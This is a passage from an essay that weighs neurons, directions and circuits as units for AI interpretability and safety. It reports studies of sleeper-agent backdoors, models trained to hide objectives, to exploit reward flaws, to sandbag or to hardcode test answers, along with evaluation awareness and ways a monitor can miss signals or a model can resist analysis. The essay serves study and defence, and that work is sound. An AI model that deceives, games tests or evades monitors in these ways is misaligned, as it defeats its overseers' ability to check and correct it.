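Now we group A, B and C into a single state, X. X always leads to X and D always leads to D. If we choose X and D half the time each, the effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description scores higher because the fine one distinguishes between A, B and C, whose differences have no effect on what happens next.

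On this criterion, a module or a trait fails as a unit if describing the model in terms of it gives no more effective information than describing the neurons. The higher-level description might still be convenient, but it would not be a better causal description.

However, this result depends heavily on how often we put the system into each state. If we put the four-state system into D half the time and into each of the others a sixth of the time, the fine description also gives 1 bit, so the coarse one has no advantage. Equal probabilities are a natural default, but in a language model they would cover many combinations of activations that never occur on real text. There are also far too many states to try. Even if each of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons could only be on or off, a single token position would have 2 to the power of 459,000 states. Researchers would have to group the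 states before calculating anything, and the answer could depend on how they grouped them.

He and colleagues use "emergence" more loosely, for effects that we can't see in any single part. Their example is a flock, in which each bird steers towards the average direction of its neighbours. Nobody could discover this rule by studying one bird alone, but it still describes what each bird does. The example is therefore better evidence for studying how parts interact than for using a unit larger than a bird.

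### Does the question decide?

These criteria can favour different units, and many researchers conclude that the right unit depends on the question. Each of Marr's levels contributes something the others don't, according to He and colleagues. An engineer who wants to detect refusals may need only a direction, while someone who wants to know why a particular jailbreak worked may need a circuit.

A critic could say that this excuses any choice of unit. If a list of neurons fails to predict a model's behaviour, its defenders can say it was never meant to. If a trait direction doesn't show how the model produces an answer, its defenders can say the same. Joshi and colleagues have a related concern about what some researchers call pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by how well they do on a measurable task rather than by whether they explain the model. They accept that this can be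 useful, but object that success on the task doesn't show when the method will work elsewhere.

Hu and colleagues treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and suggest two constraints on it. First, researchers should specify the behaviour precisely enough to know what kind of organisation an explanation has to capture. Second, they should compare the unit with those at neighbouring levels. If a neuron seems to respond to something important, they can check whether the information is still there without it. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, the combined activity of many neurons still carried information about a task after researchers excluded the neurons that individually responded to it. If a pattern across many neurons seems important, researchers can check whether a few neurons would be enough. Some single units in image networks do affect behaviour in ways that match their apparent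 meaning, so the larger unit is not always the right one.

An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. When researchers briefly silenced one region in the brains of zebra finches, the birds' singing immediately got worse. Permanent damage to the same region also impaired their singing, but they recovered. The sudden silencing had probably disrupted other regions, which could adapt when they had more time. From the first result alone, researchers might have concluded that the region was essential for song.

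Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly what quantity they are estimating, which interventions they mean, and which rival explanations their evidence can't separate. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A magnet will reveal the difference even though looking at the filings or weighing them won't. Similarly, two accounts of a model may predict the same results for every experiment so far, and either could be right until someone finds an experiment for which their predictions differ.

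These requirements make it much harder to defend a unit by appealing to pluralism. For example, someone who proposes hallucination neurons has to say in advance whether they can be used to detect false answers in one subject, detect them in every subject, or prevent them. Vaddi and Vaddi's results support the first claim and count against the second.

Explanations at different levels also have to be consistent with each other, even when they answer different questions. Suppose researchers conclude from a model's behaviour that it deceives people only when it believes nobody is checking. The model must then represent, in some form, whether anyone is checking, and changing that representation should change how often it deceives. If researchers find what looks like this representation but changing it makes no difference, they may have found the wrong one or misdescribed the behaviour.

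## Whether safety work needs units larger than neurons

Some critics argue that neuron-level research can't tell us whether a model is safe, however accurate it is. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's safety depends on its goals, on whether it deceives people, and on its stable dispositions.
2. Goals, deception and dispositions belong to structures larger than neurons.
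3. Machine-learning research mostly studies activity below that scale.
4. So this research does not tell us whether a model is safe.

### Goals, dispositions and exceptions

The first premise fits the danger that worries many alignment researchers most, a capable model that pursues aims its developers didn't intend and hides this from them. It fits some other dangers less well. A model that can explain how to make a biological weapon is dangerous because of the information it can give, whatever its goals are, and developers can reduce that danger without describing the model's internals. Barez and colleagues report that one team filtered material on biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models remained resistant to learning the material after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of it.

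Other failures are too narrow to count as dispositions. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained models to take shortcuts on medical questions, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. A doctor would want to know about such a shortcut, but it is neither a goal nor a deception.

Even behaviour that looks malicious can depend on a narrow condition. In the "sleeper agent" experiments, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. An auditor who knew only how the model usually behaved would have missed it.

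The second premise depends on what "larger" means. Malice in GPT-4o affects a wide range of behaviour, but the toxic persona direction showed that it doesn't need a large structure. Similarly, in a later study of sleeper agents, linear probes predicted from the activations whether the trigger was present, with an AUROC above 0.99.

Deception may be more complicated, and it sounds more like a circuit than a direction. To deceive someone, a model presumably has to represent what is true and what the other person believes, and then use the difference between the two.

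Some safety problems may need a unit larger than a whole model. One group of alignment researchers worries that AI systems that are safe individually could cause harm when networked together. A description of one model might not reveal this risk, whatever unit it used.

### What researchers study now

The third premise is out of date. Barez and colleagues note that the usual way to assess a model is to test its outputs, so the premise could at best apply to interpretability. Even within interpretability, two of the six research programmes they describe study how models change during training, and another has models explain themselves.

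Researchers who look inside a finished model now mostly use units other than single neurons. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared five tools for examining a model's internals, none of which examines neurons one at a time. Two steer the model with directions, and one lists SAE features. The fourth, the logit lens, translates a middle layer's activations into the tokens they most resemble. The fifth, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

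Critics can more easily defend a weaker version of the premise. They can fairly say that researchers have not yet shown how explanations of small parts add up to an explanation of a disposition, and some doubt they ever will. Explaining features and circuits is still far from explaining a model's goals. Barez and colleagues say that the most ambitious attempts at complete explanations have succeeded mainly in small, controlled settings. They also describe the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer as largely untested.

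### The argument from complexity

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers should study AI models from the top down, and they favour representation engineering. They regard the models as complex systems, with huge numbers of components and properties that don't appear in just a few of those components. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule of air, and psychologists don't work out how much each neuron contributed to a decision.

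The comparison with the weather is weakened because neurons in a trained network aren't interchangeable. Meteorologists can use temperature and pressure instead of tracking individual molecules because molecules of the same gas are interchangeable. An average over thousands of neurons could easily hide the effect of one, such as the neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that often switched the answer from the capital to the state.

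Their argument about compression is better. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, developers could presumably replace the model with something much simpler. An explanation therefore has to leave things out, and it will tend to omit unusual cases, where the risks often are.

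But this counts at least as much against large units. "The model is honest" is much shorter than a description of a circuit and leaves out more exceptions. For example, Qwen's position on the Assistant axis left most of the variation in its harmful answers unexplained. The argument also applies only if we want to explain the whole model at once. Someone who wants to know why a sleeper agent inserts flaws in 2024 needs to explain only that exception, which could take only a short explanation.

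Hendrycks and Hiscott also think that more than a decade of mechanistic research has produced almost nothing useful. In a 2021 study of BERT, an older language model, the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron seemed to share a theme, but the theme disappeared when the researchers used a different collection of texts. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Those components accounted for the task less well when its format changed slightly.

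These are fair criticisms, but not all of their examples are relevant. One is a study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a decision. The maps barely changed after researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. That is a serious fault, but saliency maps describe the input, so we can infer little about neurons or circuits from their failure.

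*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers the wider criticism of interpretability with a list of practical successes. One is the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier appearance of the current token and copy what came after it. This discovery led to improvements in state-space models, a different kind of network. Studying small parts can therefore be useful, but in this case the result was more capable models rather than safer ones.

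### Predictions without shortcuts

Another objection is that even a good explanation may not let us predict what an advanced AI will do. Some calculations have shortcuts. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 5,050 immediately. A process is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the only way to find the result is to go through the steps.

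One critic, with a background in biology and social science, thinks that ecosystems are irreducible and that an advanced AI interacting with the world probably would be too. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in millions of years, but ecologists often can't say which species of tree will fill a particular gap in a forest, though they may be able to predict the mixture of species. The critic concludes that coarse descriptions can give a limited range of reliable predictions in unfamiliar conditions, and that the best safety plans are simple ones, such as restricting what an AI can do.

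This argument rests mostly on the analogy with living systems. The critic also blames irreducibility for the failure of the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its parts. But a neuroscientist who opposed the project at the time called the simulation "radically premature", which is a different complaint. AI researchers also have a network they can run exactly, which the project never had.

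Safety checks don't always require a long-range prediction. A probe can detect a sleeper agent's trigger without predicting the code the model will write. The critic thinks the most efficient way to predict a complex AI's behaviour is to run it in the environment where it will work. But the AI might do irreversible harm there, which is why Filan wanted to check a system's structure before deployment.

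### When the architecture changes

Findings about small parts may also go out of date. The group that worries about networks of AI systems argues that mechanistic research depends on models keeping roughly their present structure as they become more capable, and on that structure remaining useful for predicting behaviour. Developers could undermine these assumptions by giving a model new tools or replacing the transformer with another design. Later, AI systems might modify themselves or design successors that people barely understand.

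Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted steering, knowledge editing and some other methods, with varying success, to designs such as Mamba and RWKV, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using standard attention. Diffusion language models are likely to be harder, because they fill in many tokens at once over several passes, whereas many current methods study the choice of a single next token. Even the mixture-of-experts design causes difficulties. When a researcher alters an activation in one layer, later layers may send the token to different experts, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the altered activation from that of the new route.

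Such changes are especially likely to make a list of neurons out of date, but researchers also have to find trait directions again for each model. A procedure such as "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin", or a method for finding directions, is more likely to still apply.

A new tool changes what a model can do without changing its weights, which is a problem for explanations based on internal units of any size. To find out what a model will do with a new tool, developers have to test the two together.

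### What a coarse description leaves free

The best reason to study small parts is that a coarse description can miss things the model does. Suppose a monitor adds the activations of two neurons and raises an alarm if the total isn't 6. Activations of 3 and 3 pass, and so do activations of 5 and 1. The difference between the two activations could therefore carry a signal that the monitor can't detect. Similarly, a monitor that reads one direction in a 2,304-dimensional residual stream ignores the other 2,303 dimensions.

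A participant in the dialogue with Benson-Tilsen worried that if people don't understand how low-level activity gives rise to an AI's mental states, a sufficiently intelligent AI that does understand could exploit that gap in their understanding, and they wouldn't foresee it.

Benson-Tilsen replied that people couldn't stop such an AI even if they understood the lower level, because it would exploit that level anyway or find something else to exploit. But understanding its mental states might help them build an AI that doesn't want to. He concluded that low-level knowledge is not enough and probably not necessary.

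His reply is convincing against any plan to outwit a far more intelligent adversary. It is less convincing for current models, or for checks that developers make during training, before a system is capable enough to evade them. Developers who tried to build an AI that wants the right things would still have to check whether they had succeeded. A direction that seems to track honesty may track something else, and to find out, researchers may have to look at smaller parts to see what activates the direction and what it affects.

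More detailed analysis can be wrong too. Barez and colleagues describe three attempts to explain how neural networks learn group operations, a family of mathematical operations that includes clock arithmetic. The second team argued that the first explanation was incomplete, and the third showed that both were. Researchers had far more control over this task than they have over a chatbot's behaviour. Barez and colleagues also warn that a capable enough model might learn to resist analysis, for example by spreading a computation over many components.

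### Auditing games

Researchers can compare units directly by testing which ones help people find a hidden problem in a model. In an auditing game, they train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Sam Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025, using a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in its reward system. Three of the four teams discovered the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

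This success can't be credited to any one unit, because the teams used different techniques, some of which relied only on outputs. In one output-only technique, auditors get the model to write the user's next message instead of its own, which can reveal things it has learned to conceal when answering. But in another game, auditors who could only read outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

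Human auditors can't take the same test twice, so AuditBench uses an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. Its main tests involve 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours. These include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the behaviour, and the researchers counted a run as successful if any guess was right. They ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

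| Extra tool | What it uses | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | Outputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | Outputs | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer the agent has begun, with a helper | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | A direction | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes a varied set of prompts and collects the results. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Much of the gain therefore came from making the tools easy to use, and internal tools might improve with similar help.

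How much the internal tools helped depended on how the model had been trained. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% with models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. They made little difference with models that had learned from example conversations. After the stronger training against confession, agents with internal tools did slightly worse than agents with none. Activation oracles and a second kind of steering were the most useful, while SAE features and the logit lens helped very little on average.

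Features did help in one case. The agent found one model's opposition to AI regulation in only one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, but in eight with SAE features. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about policy. But an activation oracle raised the figure to 14, and two of the output-based tools to 15.

In another case, the agent didn't use a good clue from the features. The model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have understood the clue.

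The highest score for output-based auditing probably overstates how well the method works in general. Having the model continue raw text worked in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents, perhaps because those models reproduced parts of the documents. A model that developed a bad trait during ordinary training might have no such documents to reproduce.

### Planted behaviour and natural behaviour

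*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that we don't know whether success on planted behaviours carries over to behaviours that arise naturally. Training a model on a narrow subject can leave obvious traces. In one experiment, an agent that compared activations from before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that relied on prompting. Developers looking for a natural behaviour may not have an earlier version of the model to compare.

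Planted behaviours can also make tools that inspect a model's internals look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace examined 80 small models from *Pando* (2026), a benchmark in which each model follows a hidden rule for a decision, such as whether to buy a car. The original training had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation. The researchers retrained the same starting model on the same rules by a different method, which avoided much of the damage. The logit lens became better at revealing the rule in the models whose general ability improved most.

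A similar pattern appeared in 19 models with harmless quirks, where the success of the logit lens correlated at 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge. These are only correlations, and they don't extend to every tool. But a tool may score poorly partly because the test model was badly made.

*Pando* also varies whether the models explain their decisions. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or misleading, gradient attribution, which estimates importance from slopes, had some advantage. This matters for safety because we can't expect a deceptive model to explain itself honestly.

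The best practical example involves a behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when a prompt contained signs of a test, which made the results of Anthropic's safety evaluations hard to interpret. Researchers tested the model again while steering it with an activation direction that suppressed this evaluation awareness. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses this as an example of simple steering working better than more complex methods.

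Ordinary output testing was a poor alternative because outputs in a test might differ from outputs elsewhere. The steered model is not a perfect guide to normal use either, since the direction may change more than the model's awareness of being tested. But the researchers got a useful result without explaining any individual neurons or finding a large structure.

### Pragmatic and ambitious research

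Results like these have influenced a dispute about what interpretability research should aim for. In late 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They now prefer to work on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in current models, such as finding a planted objective, that stand in for future safety problems. They start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if these fail. They still allow curiosity-driven research, but suggest giving it a time limit and checking the findings on a proxy task.

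Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. Nanda doesn't see a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, disagreed in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks the field is making good progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, partly through his own team's work on models with sparse weights. He also argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on. Barez and colleagues describe another argument for this programme, which is that only a complete account can rule out hidden failures. Gao accepts that current methods fall far short of a complete account. He proposes measuring them against loose standards first and tightening the standards as the methods improve.

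One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* objected that no one can fully understand a model, because it absorbs more detail about the world than anyone can hold in mind. This resembles Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about compression. The commenter also suggested a more modest goal, that a person should be able to answer any particular question about the model given enough time. That would avoid the memory problem, but finding an answer could still take far too long.

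The pragmatic programme has critics too. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who look inside a model must do extra work yet compete with methods that don't require it, so the research that survives is what scores best rather than what gives the most understanding. In AuditBench, for example, the SAE tool needed several stages of filtering and still did worse than well-designed prompts. But if the aim is to find a hidden behaviour, the comparison is fair, and an auditor with limited time should use the prompts.

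*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each side is right about something important but has missed something else. It credits the pragmatic programme with staying close to real behaviour and data.

The dispute between pragmatic and ambitious researchers is only indirectly about the size of the unit. In practice, pragmatic researchers tend to use directions and outputs, while ambitious ones mostly study features and circuits. But a pragmatic researcher would use a single neuron if it worked better than the alternatives, and an ambitious one hopes to explain dispositions eventually.

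Barez and colleagues recommend both programmes, pragmatic research for immediate safety measures and ambitious research for people who mainly want a long-term guarantee that a model has no harmful behaviours. They rate pragmatic methods as easier to apply to large models and ambitious ones as harder for a deceptive model to fool. The second rating is a judgement about what ambitious methods could do if they succeeded, since nobody has a complete explanation of a leading model to test. One obstacle is computing time, because training the cross-layer transcoders that researchers use for attribution graphs can take thousands of processor hours even for a model with nine billion parameters.

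A guarantee would also depend on how much of the model the researchers had examined. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that studies 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception. Such a circuit could still be in the other 70%. They want researchers to state exactly what they searched and with which tools, and to combine the analysis with behavioural tests. They suggest that partial understanding and strong behavioural safeguards may be enough for most AI services, but that developers may need to understand more before they deploy a model for high-stakes uses.
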